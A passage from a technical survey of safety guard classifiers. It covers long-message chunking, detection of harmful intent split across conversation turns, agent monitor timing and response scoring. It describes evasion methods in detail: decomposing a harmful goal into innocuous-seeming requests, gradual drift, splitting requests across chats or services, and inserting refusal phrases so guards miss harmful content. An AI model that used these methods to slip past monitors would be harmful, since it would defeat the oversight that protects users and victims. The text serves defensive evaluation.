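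Chen and colleagues also tried keeping the text whole and sharpening the attention of the parts of the guard that respond most to harmful passages. This raised average F1 to 76, less than chunking did, but the false positive rate was also lower, at 22%. The method requires access to the guard's weights, so operators can't use it on a guard they reach only through another company's service.

If neighbouring pieces overlap by 64 tokens, any passage of up to 64 tokens will appear whole in at least one piece, even if a boundary falls inside it. For a 2,560-token message split into 256-token pieces, this overlap increases the number of pieces from 10 to 13. A 128-token overlap requires 19 pieces, which nearly doubles the original compute and creates more opportunities for false alarms. But two sentences 500 tokens apart will still never appear in the same piece. To catch those, the operator also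 has to check the whole message or the answer, where the target model may have combined them.

A summary could bring the complaint and the question together in a few lines and remove most of the filler. None of these studies tested that approach, but the attention experiment in *LongGuard* suggests that recall could depend heavily on what the summary keeps. Recall was 70% when the guards could attend only to the harmful passage, and 24% when they could attend only to an equal amount of filler. A summariser might omit a brief harmful request from a long report, or restate it in milder words that the guard is more likely to miss. The summariser also has to process the whole message before the guard can start, which adds delay and compute.

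An operator who wants to try summaries can run the split-sentence test on them and record how often the summary keeps the content of both sentences. Until that rate is very high, the guard should check both the summary and the original message.

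## Testing intent spread over several turns

If the user complained about the dog in one message and asked about poisonous food in the next, a prompt-only guard would receive only the question. To catch the plan, the operator has to give the guard some information about the earlier turns and decide how much to include.

### The same message after two conversations

Suppose a user writes "Now sign it with her name" in two different conversations. In the first, the user has explained that their grandmother has hurt her hand and wants to thank a neighbour for some flowers, and the target model has drafted the note. In the second, the user has mentioned wanting the job of a colleague who is away this week, and the target model has drafted a resignation letter to the colleague's manager. The request is safe in the first conversation, but in the second the user is asking for a forged resignation.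 A prompt-only guard gives the same verdict both times because it receives the same six words.

The forged resignation is an example of decomposition, in which a user divides a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define it formally. A user splits a harmful goal h into requests q₁ to q_k such that

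q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ q_k ⊨ h, and q_i ⊭ h for every i.

The symbol ⊨ means "is enough to achieve", so the requests together achieve the goal but none does alone. A user could request a resignation letter for their own use, and a request to sign something achieves nothing without a letter.

This definition concerns what a request achieves, regardless of how it looks, so a request can fall short of the final goal and still look alarming. In one of the benchmark's conversations, the user asks for a deceptive email that collects passwords, long before the final step of sending the stolen data away. A guard could flag the request for that email without seeing the rest of the conversation. Success on decomposed requests therefore counts as evidence of connecting turns only if the guard misses the same requests when it sees them one at a time.

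*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) lists other ways intent can spread over turns. A conversation can drift from a harmless goal to a harmful one, or a user can keep rewording a request until the target model stops refusing. A user can also collect facts about a person that are harmless separately but together identify the person.

### How much of the conversation to check

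The operator can check the last message, the last few turns or the full conversation, or keep a running score that summarises the earlier checks. The table compares these four options for a 20-turn conversation, assuming that every message and reply is 100 tokens long and that the guard runs each time the user writes.

| What the guard uses | Tokens it reads | What it misses in the resignation example |
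|---|---|---|
| Last message | 2,000 | The colleague and the letter |
| Last three user messages and the replies between them | 9,400 | The colleague, if one unrelated message comes in between |
| Full conversation | 40,000 | Nothing, if the guard connects the parts |
| Last message and a running score | 2,000 | The content of all earlier messages |

Without caching, checking the full conversation at every turn means processing 100n² tokens for n turns, so doubling the number of turns quadruples the number of tokens. A small model can reduce the compute this takes. Pramod and colleagues found that monitors given the whole conversation still had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on decomposition when running on a model with 2 billion parameters.

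Harmless text also dilutes the evidence and lowers recall in long conversations, as *LongGuard* measured in long messages. Classifying only a fixed window of recent turns reduces the filler, but it fails whenever the user states the purpose early and makes the decisive request late.

### A running score

A running score combines the guard's score for the current message with a reduced share of the previous total:

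S = 0.7 × previous S + current score.

The application flags the conversation when S exceeds 0.5. These invented scores show how it works:

| Turn | Suspicious conversation: current score | S | Harmless chat: current score | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| 4 | | | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| 5 | | | 0.18 | 0.499 |
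| 6 | | | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Every message in the suspicious conversation scores 0.5 or lower, but the total crosses the threshold at the third turn. The harmless chat also crosses the threshold, at the sixth turn, even though nothing in the chat has changed.

If every message scores x, the total approaches x / (1 − 0.7), or 3.3 times x. Any chat with a constant score above 0.15 will therefore cross 0.5 if it goes on long enough. Raising the threshold to 0.65 separates the two conversations in the table, since the harmless total can never exceed 0.60. But a chat that scored 0.20 every turn would still cross 0.65 on the eleventh turn.

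A better correction is to subtract the usual score of the product's harmless messages and keep the total from falling below zero. With 0.18 subtracted at each turn, the harmless chat stays at zero and the suspicious conversation reaches 0.26 at the third turn, so a threshold of 0.25 would catch it. The operator has to measure the usual score on the product's own traffic, because a medical assistant's harmless messages may score higher than a travel assistant's.

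The larger problem is that a running score adds up suspicion without using the content of earlier messages, and no choice of numbers fixes that. If each request scores 0.02, the total can never exceed 0.07. The three messages that lead to the forged resignation could easily each score that low. A running score helps when several messages are mildly suspicious, but it can't detect a goal that is visible only when someone reads the messages together.

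A message's contribution also shrinks to 3% of its original size after ten turns, so a user who returns to a harmful goal after a long digression starts almost from zero. Replacing 0.7 with a number closer to 1 slows this decay but raises the totals of harmless conversations.

### A network trained to score whole sessions

Mishra and colleagues tried to improve on a simple sum by tracking what happens over the session. One of their signals measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening purpose. A small encoder turns each into a vector, e₀ for the opening and e_t for turn t, and the drift is

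1 − cos(e₀, e_t),

which is zero when the two vectors point the same way. A second signal counts the sensitive facts that the model has disclosed about each person or organisation, and a third rises when the model refuses less often than before.

A weighted sum of the three signals did little better than chance on the team's own benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.60. CRA-Net, a recurrent network with about 52,000 parameters, did much better. At each turn, it takes the three signals and five other numbers, including a score from an existing message filter, and passes a compact record of the session to the next turn.

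The team trained CRA-Net on synthetic conversations, then tested it on 972 conversations written by people. Of these, 750 were attacks from the CoSafe dataset, in which the user approaches a harmful request gradually, and 222 were ordinary chats from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had made public. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.919 for CRA-Net and 0.695 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard had both scored above 0.99 on the synthetic conversations, so the synthetic test did not reveal Llama Guard's weakness.

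Qwen3Guard's result shows that a small guard can separate these two groups when it receives the full transcript, but not that it does so by connecting the turns. The attacks and the chats came from different sources, and the team had removed chats containing unsafe keywords, so a guard could do well by recognising topics or alarming words. The comparison doesn't include a run of Qwen3Guard on the last message alone, which would have shown how much the history contributed.

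The paper also reports that Qwen3Guard flags every harmless chat when its threshold is low enough to catch 90% of the attacks. That can't be right if its AUROC is 0.997, because a classifier with that false positive rate could have an AUROC of at most 0.95. An operator should measure the false positive rate separately before relying on either figure.

### Length and synthetic data as shortcuts

All 972 conversations have three user turns to avoid a serious flaw in the original CoSafe data, where every gradual attack has three user turns and every comparison conversation has one. Counting the turns separates those groups perfectly, and the weighted sum of the three signals also reached an AUROC of 0.9999. When Mishra and colleagues compared the same attacks with harmless chats of equal length, the weighted sum's AUROC fell to 0.08. The harmless chats moved between topics more than the attacks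 did, so the drift signal gave them higher scores.

CRA-Net depends on synthetic data, which introduces shortcuts the model can learn. The team built its first benchmark from 75 sentence templates, and CRA-Net reached an AUROC of 0.993. When the team had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the templates, then retrained and retested the model, the AUROC dropped to 0.829. A variant trained to ignore which kind of attack a conversation came from scored 0.919 in both tests.

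CRA-Net did worse on unfamiliar kinds of attack. When the team trained it on four other kinds but not on decomposed requests, its AUROC on decomposed requests was 0.34, worse than chance. A network like this is reliable only on patterns that resemble its training data.

Thresholds didn't carry over either. At the threshold the team chose on synthetic conversations, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.8%. On a larger synthetic benchmark with five kinds of attack, a threshold of 0.476 caught 90% of attacks, but at that threshold the variant also flagged every one of 1,000 ShareGPT chats. At 0.492, it flagged none of the chats and caught every synthetic attack. A small shift in the product's traffic could have as large an effect as this 0.016 change in threshold.

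CRA-Net is also slower than its size suggests. The network takes 0.2 milliseconds for a session of eight turns, but computing its inputs takes 73 milliseconds per turn on a laptop-class processor and 1.7 seconds per turn in a session of 128 turns. Llama Guard 3 processed a whole eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds. CRA-Net's advantage is that a reviewer can inspect its score at each turn and the signals behind it.

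### When the flag comes

A guard can correctly flag a harmful conversation but do so too late to prevent the harm. This matters most for agents, language models that can use tools such as email, because nobody can recall data an agent has already sent. Pramod and colleagues therefore measured when monitors raise their first flag in about 6,200 traces, which are records of everything a user, an agent and its tools send to each other.

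The decomposition traces build on DecomposedHarm, a dataset from a 2025 study by Yueh-Han Chen, Joshi and colleagues. According to Pramod and colleagues, the DecomposedHarm researchers turned harmful agent tasks into sequences of requests that each seem harmless, had people check them, and tested monitors that read the user's requests as they accumulated. The monitors worked well even on cheap models, but recognition got worse when the researchers mixed in unrelated harmless requests. The researchers gave a monitor full credit for any flag at or before the request that made the goal achievable, even if it flagged the user's first message.

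The new benchmark uses 582 of those harmful sequences, with three to thirteen requests each, and 583 harmless ones. Google's Gemma 4 played the agent and simulated the tools. For each harmful trace, the team defined a harm window,

W = [E, O],

where E is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful and O is the action that carries out the final goal. In the trace with the deceptive email, the agent commits to sending it at message 25 and mails the stolen passwords at message 68. A first flag anywhere between those messages counts as on time.

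The team tested 17 monitor configurations. These are results for five of them on decomposition, all with Gemma as the monitor and a false positive rate of at most 10%:

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUROC | Recall | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| User messages and tool outputs so far | Whether the goal is harmful | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% |
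| Full conversation | The intent of the tasks together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Full conversation | The agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations extracted from the conversation | The quotations | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

A monitor that sees the history has recall 15 to 17 percentage points higher than one that sees only the agent's current message. The current message alone gives an AUROC of 0.904, which suggests that many of these decomposed tasks include steps that look harmful by themselves. A test made only of harmless-looking steps would probably show a larger benefit from the history.

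Almost all the mistimed flags came before the window. Many of these early flags fell on preparatory steps, and in one of the 21 that the team inspected, nothing harmful had happened yet. Counting flags up to four messages before the window as timely raised the share of timely flags by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five configurations. The true shares may be lower than those in the table, because the team chose the thresholds for timing on the same data. With thresholds fixed on separate data, the shares were about 12 points lower on average.

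An early flag can be correct for a guard that checks requests. The monitor that judges the tasks together often flagged the user message just before the agent's first harmful commitment. Blocking that message would prevent the harm, but the flag earns no credit on the benchmark because the scoring window starts with the agent's reply. A flag several turns earlier is harder to justify, since many harmless users take the same preparatory steps.

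A 10% false positive rate would also produce far too many false alarms on most live traffic. The team also made refusal twins, in which the agent declines the harmful request. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the twins on most models.

### Training on compressed conversations

A guard can use the conversation history without reading the target model's replies. Kim trained three guards on a compressed form of each conversation that lists the user's messages and omits the replies. On a benchmark of 2,037 attacks, this reduced the input for Qwen3Guard from 3,231 tokens to 173.

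The training set was small, with 779 conversations, and Kim repeated the training with three random seeds. Average recall depended heavily on the guard and on the format of the list:

| Guard | Trained on full conversations | List with hyphens | Numbered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (8B) | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% |

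The hyphenated and numbered lists contain the same messages in the same order, so a 60-point gap for Qwen3Guard is unlikely to come from what the messages mean. The main benchmark also contains no harmless conversations, so a guard that had only become more likely to answer "unsafe" would show the same gain. Kim measured false positives only on a smaller set with 93 harmless conversations. Llama Guard flagged 1.1% to 2.2% of these and caught 98% of the attacks in that set.

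The compressed list would be enough to catch the forged resignation, because the user's messages mention the colleague, the letter and the signature. It would fail if the user asked for three ideas and then wrote "Do the second one", because only the reply contains the second idea. An operator can check how often this happens by comparing the classifier's verdicts on the list and on the full conversation for a sample of real chats.

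### Training on the turn where harm begins

Training data can also teach a guard when to change its verdict. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend or partner and can become manipulative or controlling. A language model simulated users in 1,300 situations and talked to ten companion models. The companions gave at least one unsafe reply in 9.8% of one-turn conversations and 28.1% of seven-turn conversations.

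That increase doesn't show that later replies are more dangerous. If each reply had an independent 9.8% chance of being unsafe, 51% of the seven-turn conversations would contain an unsafe reply. The simulated users were also instructed to provoke a particular harm. But checking only the opening exchange would miss most of the unsafe seven-turn conversations. The first reply was unsafe in only 16% of them, and in 44% the first unsafe reply came after the third turn.

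To train their guard, CompanionGuard, Liao and colleagues found the first unsafe reply in each failed conversation. They labelled the conversation up to the previous reply "safe" and the conversation including the unsafe reply "unsafe". The two examples differ by only one exchange, so the guard can't get both right by recognising the topic or the user. If it had seen only complete conversations, it could have learned to flag the topic from the start.

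CompanionGuard's F1, averaged over categories, was 68.3, compared with 37.4 for GPT-OSS-Safeguard with the same policy. CompanionGuard had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of simulated conversation used to test it. It judges the companion's reply, so it can't replace a check on the user's message. A developer of prompt guards could build similar pairs by cutting conversations just before and just after the user message that makes the harmful goal clear.

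### The same case in several formats

A guard trained on single messages may also fail on a conversation because the format is unfamiliar. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and presented each as a prompt, a response, a conversation, a record of one agent's actions and a record of several agents working together. They then trained the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard to represent the five versions of each case alike.

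For each version i, the guard computes a vector z_i. For another version p of the same case with the same label, the training minimises

−log [exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i · z_a / τ)],

where the sum runs over the version p and the other examples in the comparison, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates them. The loss falls when the two versions of one case have similar vectors and other cases have different ones. Ordinary training on the labels continues at the same time.

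UniGuard's F1 rose by an average of 45 points over three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats, and its scores on ordinary prompts and responses hardly changed. The three benchmarks contain agent records and inputs with custom policies, so they don't measure whether the guard detects decomposition in a chat. When a conversation is generated from a single harmful prompt, one turn may also still make the harm obvious. UniGuard is good evidence that format matters and that a modest amount of data can reduce the problem, but a developer would still need conversations in which no single turn reveals the harm.

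### Reasoning about the whole conversation in the target model

Another approach is to change the target model instead of the guard. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to examine the conversation before each reply. The model looks for signs of manipulation, writes out a harmless and a hostile reading of the user's aim, scores both, and then answers, answers cautiously or refuses.

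Seven multi-turn attack methods succeeded 14.5% of the time on average against the defended model, compared with 74.9% against the original model and 31.4% against the best alternative defence. The defended model still complied with 93.3% of requests in tests of excessive refusal. These results are for a model that writes answers, and they may not carry over to a separate guard.

Miah and colleagues included in their training data 600 harmless conversations that move gradually towards a sensitive question, as many attacks do. This idea applies to guards because, without such examples, a classifier could learn that a gradual approach to a sensitive subject is always hostile.

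### A test with identical last messages

A tester can measure the effect of history by writing pairs of conversations that end in the same message, like the thank-you note and the resignation. The two conversations in each pair should have the same number of turns and about the same length, so that the guard can't use either as a shortcut. Annotators should read each conversation separately and agree on its label.

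On such pairs, a prompt-only guard must flag the harmless and harmful versions equally often, and its AUROC must be exactly 0.5. Any other result means that the guard is receiving information from earlier turns, or that its scores vary from run to run. The tester can then run the same guard on the last three turns, on the user's messages alone and on the full conversation:

| Result | Likely reason | What to try |
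|---|---|---|
| Full conversation separates the pairs, last three turns don't | The evidence is too far back | A longer window |
| Full conversation separates them, user messages don't | The replies contain some of the evidence | Including the replies |
| Nothing separates them | The guard receives the evidence but doesn't combine it | Training on conversations, or another guard |

For decomposition, the tester should also score each user message alone. If the guard flags any of them, the conversation belongs in a separate group, because catching it doesn't require memory. To measure forgetting, the tester can insert unrelated harmless requests between the relevant ones. In one part of their benchmark, Pramod and colleagues did this with a probability of 50% at each possible position. A guard test could use fixed gaps of zero, two and eight turns to show where recall begins to fall.

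To judge timing, annotators can read a conversation one message at a time and mark where they would intervene. They will often disagree by a turn or two. When Pramod and colleagues had two language models mark the start of harm in 40 traces, the models chose the same message in 67.5% of them. A tester should therefore report how many turns early or late each flag came, as well as the share of flags that fell within a fixed window.

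### False alarms, cost and privacy

False alarms add up over the turns of a conversation, as they do over the pieces of a long message. If errors are independent, a false positive rate of 1% per turn gives an 18% chance of at least one false alarm over 20 turns. Errors probably cluster in conversations about sensitive subjects, so the same users would get most of the false alarms. The operator should set the threshold using whole conversations and report the false positive rate separately for short and long ones.

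After flagging a borderline remark, a guard that reads the full conversation may also flag an innocent follow-up question, because the remark is still in its input. The response to a conversation-level flag should therefore usually be milder than a block. Mishra and colleagues suggest asking what the user intends, then adding confirmation steps or switching to a more cautious model, and ending the session only if the risk persists.

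Checking the conversation history raises privacy questions that checking a single message mostly avoids. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a form of surveillance and warn that its false alarms may send harmless conversations to human reviewers. If another company runs the guard, the operator sends it the full transcript at every turn. A running score needs less data, because the application can keep one number and discard the text, but it catches less. Sending only the user's messages reduces the amount of text but still includes the most personal part.

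A guard that reads a whole conversation still has no access to anything outside it. A user can split a request across chats, accounts or companies' products, for example by asking for the resignation letter in one chat and the signature in another. Pramod and colleagues describe the same problem for agents that delegate work. If one agent sends each part of a task to a different helper, no helper's record contains the goal. The delegating agent's record does contain it, so an operator who controls that agent can monitor for it there.

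When a person divides the work between separate services, no single service has a record of all the requests. An operator could link a user's chats and accounts to find some of the related requests, but this would mean keeping much more data about everyone else. The operator still could not see requests made to another company unless the companies shared their records.

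## Scoring the response as well as the prompt

A guard that reads a whole conversation can infer what the user wants, but not what the target model will write, because one model may refuse a request that another answers in full. In response scoring, the guard judges the model's actual response, either alone or together with the prompt. This also creates new errors, because a response can be long, discuss a dangerous subject responsibly, or contain both a refusal and harmful instructions.

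### Harmful request, harmful response, refusal

An operator can ask three questions about an exchange: whether the request is harmful (the prompt label), whether the response is harmful (the interaction label), and whether the target model refused. The last two need separate answers because a model can respond to a harmful request with safety advice, which is neither a refusal nor harmful, or open with a refusal and then supply what the user asked for.

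*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) counts a response as a refusal only if the model declines and withholds the harmful information. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) uses one prompt to grade the request as safe, dual-use or unsafe, and another to grade the response. The second prompt has separate yes/no questions for whether the model refused and whether the response is safe.

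Suppose a prompt-only guard always gets the prompt label right. It still makes errors in two of the four combinations of request and response:

| Request | Response | Example | Effect of the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | The model explains how to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Correct block |
| Harmful | Harmless | The model refuses and offers help with the user's own network | Needless block |
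| Harmless | Harmful | The model answers the tiger question by recommending theft from a zoo | Miss |
| Harmless | Harmless | The model explains the permit rules for owning a tiger | Correct pass |

### Replies that are unsafe only in context

Reading the response without the prompt isn't enough either. If a user praises an act of violence and the chatbot replies that it agrees, the reply is unsafe only in context. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, built one of the first datasets devoted to such cases, with about 11,500 pairs of prompts and replies. Annotators first judged each reply without its context, and the team removed any that were unsafe by themselves, so the remaining replies were safe or unsafe only because of what the user had written. Sun and colleagues credit earlier researchers, especially a team led by Emily Dinan in 2019, with showing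 that context matters.

They trained a small encoder to recognise safe replies and five kinds of unsafe reply. Adding the user's message to the reply as input raised its F1 from 70.6% to 84.0%. For replies that insult the user indirectly, F1 rose from 63.0% to 85.2%. For unqualified medical advice it rose only from 90.9% to 94.5%, probably because medical vocabulary in the reply was enough to identify most cases. The Perspective API, given only the reply, had an F1 of 11.5% on the unsafe class.

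### One prompt, seven models

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often prompt labels and interaction labels agree. The team, which is not the one that built CRA-Net, gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to judge whether each response complied with a malicious intent. After they dropped 56 responses without a clear verdict, 41,944 prompt-response pairs remained, and 1,535 of the responses (3.66%) were harmful.

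The prompt labels, which came from the source datasets, matched the interaction labels on only 50.46% of pairs. Cohen's kappa was 0.06, barely better than chance. The published totals are enough to work out the four combinations to within about 15 pairs:

| | Harmful response | Harmless response |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt labelled malicious | 1,490 | 20,730 |
| Prompt labelled benign | 50 | 19,680 |

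A guard that reproduced the prompt labels perfectly would catch 97% of the harmful responses, but only 7% of its flags would be for harmful responses. Nearly all the disagreement between prompt and response labels comes from malicious prompts that received harmless responses.

The prompt labels exaggerate the gap because "malicious" covers two kinds of prompt. Only 520 of the 3,178 malicious prompts come from a collection of plainly harmful instructions. The other 84% are prompt injections, which try to override a system's instructions but may not ask for anything harmful. A gap remains without the injections. The 520 harmful instructions produced about 3,640 responses, so even if all 1,535 harmful responses in the study were among these, at least 57% would be harmless.

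The other kind of disagreement, a harmful response to a benign prompt, may be rare partly because the study counts a response as harmful only if it complies with a malicious intent, and a benign prompt usually contains none. Under that rule, a judge might not count the advice to steal a tiger as harmful.

### Why one verdict per prompt must fail

Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 led at least one model to respond harmfully. Of those, 159 drew a harmful response from exactly one model, and only 18 from all seven. Models from the same family tended to fail on the same prompts. For example, 43 prompts drew harmful responses from all three Gemma models and no others. The share of harmful responses ranged from 1.5% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to 6.2% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

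These counts put a limit on any guard that gives one verdict per prompt for all seven models. If three models answer a prompt harmfully and four don't, flagging the prompt is wrong four times and letting it through is wrong three times. The guard makes at least one error on every prompt that divides the models, and there are

509 − 18 = 491

such prompts, so it must be wrong at least 491 times. The true minimum is higher, since many prompts divide the models more evenly than six to one. As a share of all 41,944 pairs, 491 errors is only 1.2%, but it is large beside the 1,535 harmful responses that the guard is supposed to catch.

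Most operators run one or a few target models and could train a prompt guard on each model's failures. The limit of 491 errors doesn't apply to such a guard, because its verdict on the same prompt can differ between models. The operator would have to collect new labels and retrain the guard whenever the target model changed, just as Karne's recall on answered requests has to be remeasured for each model.

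### What a classifier gains by reading the response

Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts and full responses. They then tested each with and without the response, on 6,998 pairs from prompts that the classifiers had not seen. About 249 of the test responses were harmful. The published rates imply these counts for three of the classifiers, including a DeBERTa encoder originally built to detect prompt injections:

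| Classifier | What it reads | Harmful responses caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Prompt | 152 | 175 |
| DeBERTa | Prompt and response | 188 | 104 |
| WildGuard (7B) | Prompt | 147 | 153 |
| WildGuard (7B) | Prompt and response | 189 | 139 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Prompt | 212 | About 2,770 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Prompt and response | 218 | 73 |

When DeBERTa scores the response as well as the prompt, it catches 36 more harmful responses and raises 71 fewer false alarms. Moving a threshold could improve one of these counts only by worsening the other.

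The comparison probably overstates the benefit of scoring the response, because nobody trained a classifier on the prompts alone. Llama Guard raised 2,770 false alarms when it was tested without the responses it had learned to rely on. Its AUPRC is 0.05 on prompts alone and 0.89 with the response, compared with about 0.04 by chance. A Llama Guard trained to predict interaction labels from prompts would very likely do better than 0.05.

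Training on the right labels matters too. Before fine-tuning, DeBERTa had an AUPRC of 0.07 on prompts. Fine-tuning on prompts alone raised this to 0.44, and adding the response raised it to 0.68, so more than half of the improvement came from teaching the classifier what counts as a harmful interaction. WildGuard gained more from the response. Without fine-tuning, its AUPRC was 0.04 on prompts and 0.62 with responses, so an operator with no labelled data can still benefit by passing the response to a guard built to read it.

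With only the first 30% of a response's tokens, the classifiers reached 85 to 95% of their AUPRC on full responses, and for four of the five, most of the gain came within the first 10%. Mishra and colleagues kept the thresholds chosen for full responses, so the recall and precision they report for partial ones may be lower than necessary. They also scored each prefix separately and didn't run a monitor that stops generation, so their results don't show how much harmful text users would see before the stop. A response that starts with a harmless introduction and puts the harmful part near the end would also be harder to catch early.

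### How reliable are the interaction labels?

The study relies on one language model to judge what is harmful, in both the training data and the test set. To check its judgement, two people labelled 1,050 of the pairs. The model and both people agreed on 90% of them, but one person marked 161 responses as harmful, the other 103, and the model 163. Since careful annotators can differ this much, a classifier's measured recall could change considerably depending on who labels the test set.

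The checked sample also had a higher share of responses that the judge labeled harmful, 15.5% compared with 3.7% in the full dataset. That gap is too large to be chance, so the sampling must have favored harmful responses. This makes the check more informative about harmful cases, but it also helps explain why the prompt labels matched the judge's labels on 63% of the sample and only 50% of the full dataset.

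High overall agreement can hide disagreement about the cases that matter most. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard and a judge based on DeepSeek agreed on 361 of 400 responses, most of which both labelled safe. But of the 62 responses that Llama Guard labelled unsafe, the DeepSeek judge labelled 26 safe.

### How severity changes from prompt to response

With yes/no labels, a mildly violent sentence and detailed instructions for murder also count as the same error. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) uses four severity levels: safe, low, medium and high. Annotators at Microsoft wrote 1,250 prompts about hate, sex, violence and self-harm. GPT-4 answered 289 of them and GPT-5.1 answered the rest, with content filters off, and people labelled each prompt and response independently.

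The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. (Where both were safe, the pair counts as equally severe.) Counting anything above "safe" as harmful gives these combinations:

| | Harmful response | Harmless response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 109 | 745 |
| Harmless prompt | 32 | 364 |

An operator who reviewed responses only when the prompt was harmful would review 854 responses and find 109 harmful ones, a precision of 12.8%. The operator would miss the other 32 harmful responses, so recall would be 77.3%. These figures assume perfect prompt labels. They also depend on the mix of prompts, which the annotators chose to cover every level of severity, so they don't estimate how common either error is in real traffic.

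Of the 32 misses, in which a harmless prompt led to a harmful response, 29 were of low severity and three were medium. All seven high-severity responses followed harmful prompts. In one of the medium cases, the user only stated that the thumbscrew was an instrument of torture in early modern Europe, and the model described how it crushed fingers. Under Microsoft's rules, that is violent detail the user hadn't requested, but a history teacher might consider it a good answer.

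Hu and colleagues call this pattern unsolicited elaboration. They distinguish it from compliance escalation, in which the model's response to a harmful prompt is more severe than the prompt itself. Only eight cases were compliance escalation, and annotators gave all of them the top score for relevance. A prompt guard could have caught these cases, but only a guard that reads responses could catch the unsolicited elaboration.

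A repeat of the analysis used 600 public prompts and six models. The share of harmful prompts that received a harmful response ranged from 7.4% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 27.0% for Grok 4, which supports the finding that the outcome depends on the target model. However, a language model labelled these responses, and the same kind of grader had done poorly on the human-labelled responses.

### Why responses are harder to judge

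On the human-labelled data, GPT-5 had an F1 of 86.6% at grading prompts and 31.2% at grading responses. Harmful responses were rare, which explains much of this drop. Each text received a separate verdict for each of the four categories, and the correct verdict was "harmful" for 17% of those on prompts and 3% of those on responses. GPT-5's false positive rate rose only from about 4% to 5%, but most of its flags on responses were wrong because so few responses were harmful.

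But rarity doesn't affect recall, which fell from 92% to 48%. GPT-5 missed 76 of the 146 harmful labels on responses and added 233 false ones. When language models sorted the errors by cause, the most common were educational or explanatory writing (47% of errors) and alarming words (44%). Adding a few labelled examples to the grading prompt didn't solve the problem.

Dedicated guards have a similar, smaller weakness. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, a benchmark unrelated to the defence of the same name, tested 18 guards on prompts, on final responses and on the reasoning that some models write before they respond. Fourteen of the guards did best on prompts, worse on responses and worst on reasoning:

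| Guard | F1 on prompts | F1 on responses | F1 on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (8B) | 91.2 | 84.2 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 88.4 | 83.6 | 75.7 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 88.3 | 86.1 | 84.3 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 86.4 | 69.9 | 59.6 |

Harmful cases made up 57% of the prompts and 45% of the responses, so the rarity of harmful cases explains much less of the gap here. To get this many harmful responses, the team included two target models that had been modified to stop refusing. Responses from ordinary models may be easier or harder for guards to classify.

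### When a refusal phrase hides harmful content

A guard that confuses refusal with safety can miss a harmful response that also contains words of refusal. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, traced this confusion to training data. In WildGuard's training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled harmless. In the training set for another guard, GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful.

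Developers often get harmless example responses from models that refuse harmful prompts and harmful ones from models that comply. A guard trained on these examples can easily learn to look for a refusal and ignore the rest of the response, just as a prompt classifier can learn to look for alarming words and ignore the rest of the prompt.

To test for the shortcut, Feng and colleagues added short refusal phrases to responses that people had labelled harmful, and left the prompt and the original response unchanged. The correct verdict was therefore still "harmful". Their measure, the detection failure rate, is

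DFR = (responses flagged as written but missed after at least one of three phrases) / (all harmful responses).

Responses that the guard had already missed stay in the denominator but can't count as new failures. As a control, the team repeated the test with three sentences that don't refuse anything. These are the results on 282 harmful responses from WildGuard's test set:

| Guard | DFR with refusal phrases | DFR with control sentences |
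|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner (1B) | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 (8B) | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning (4B) | 4.9% | 3.6% |

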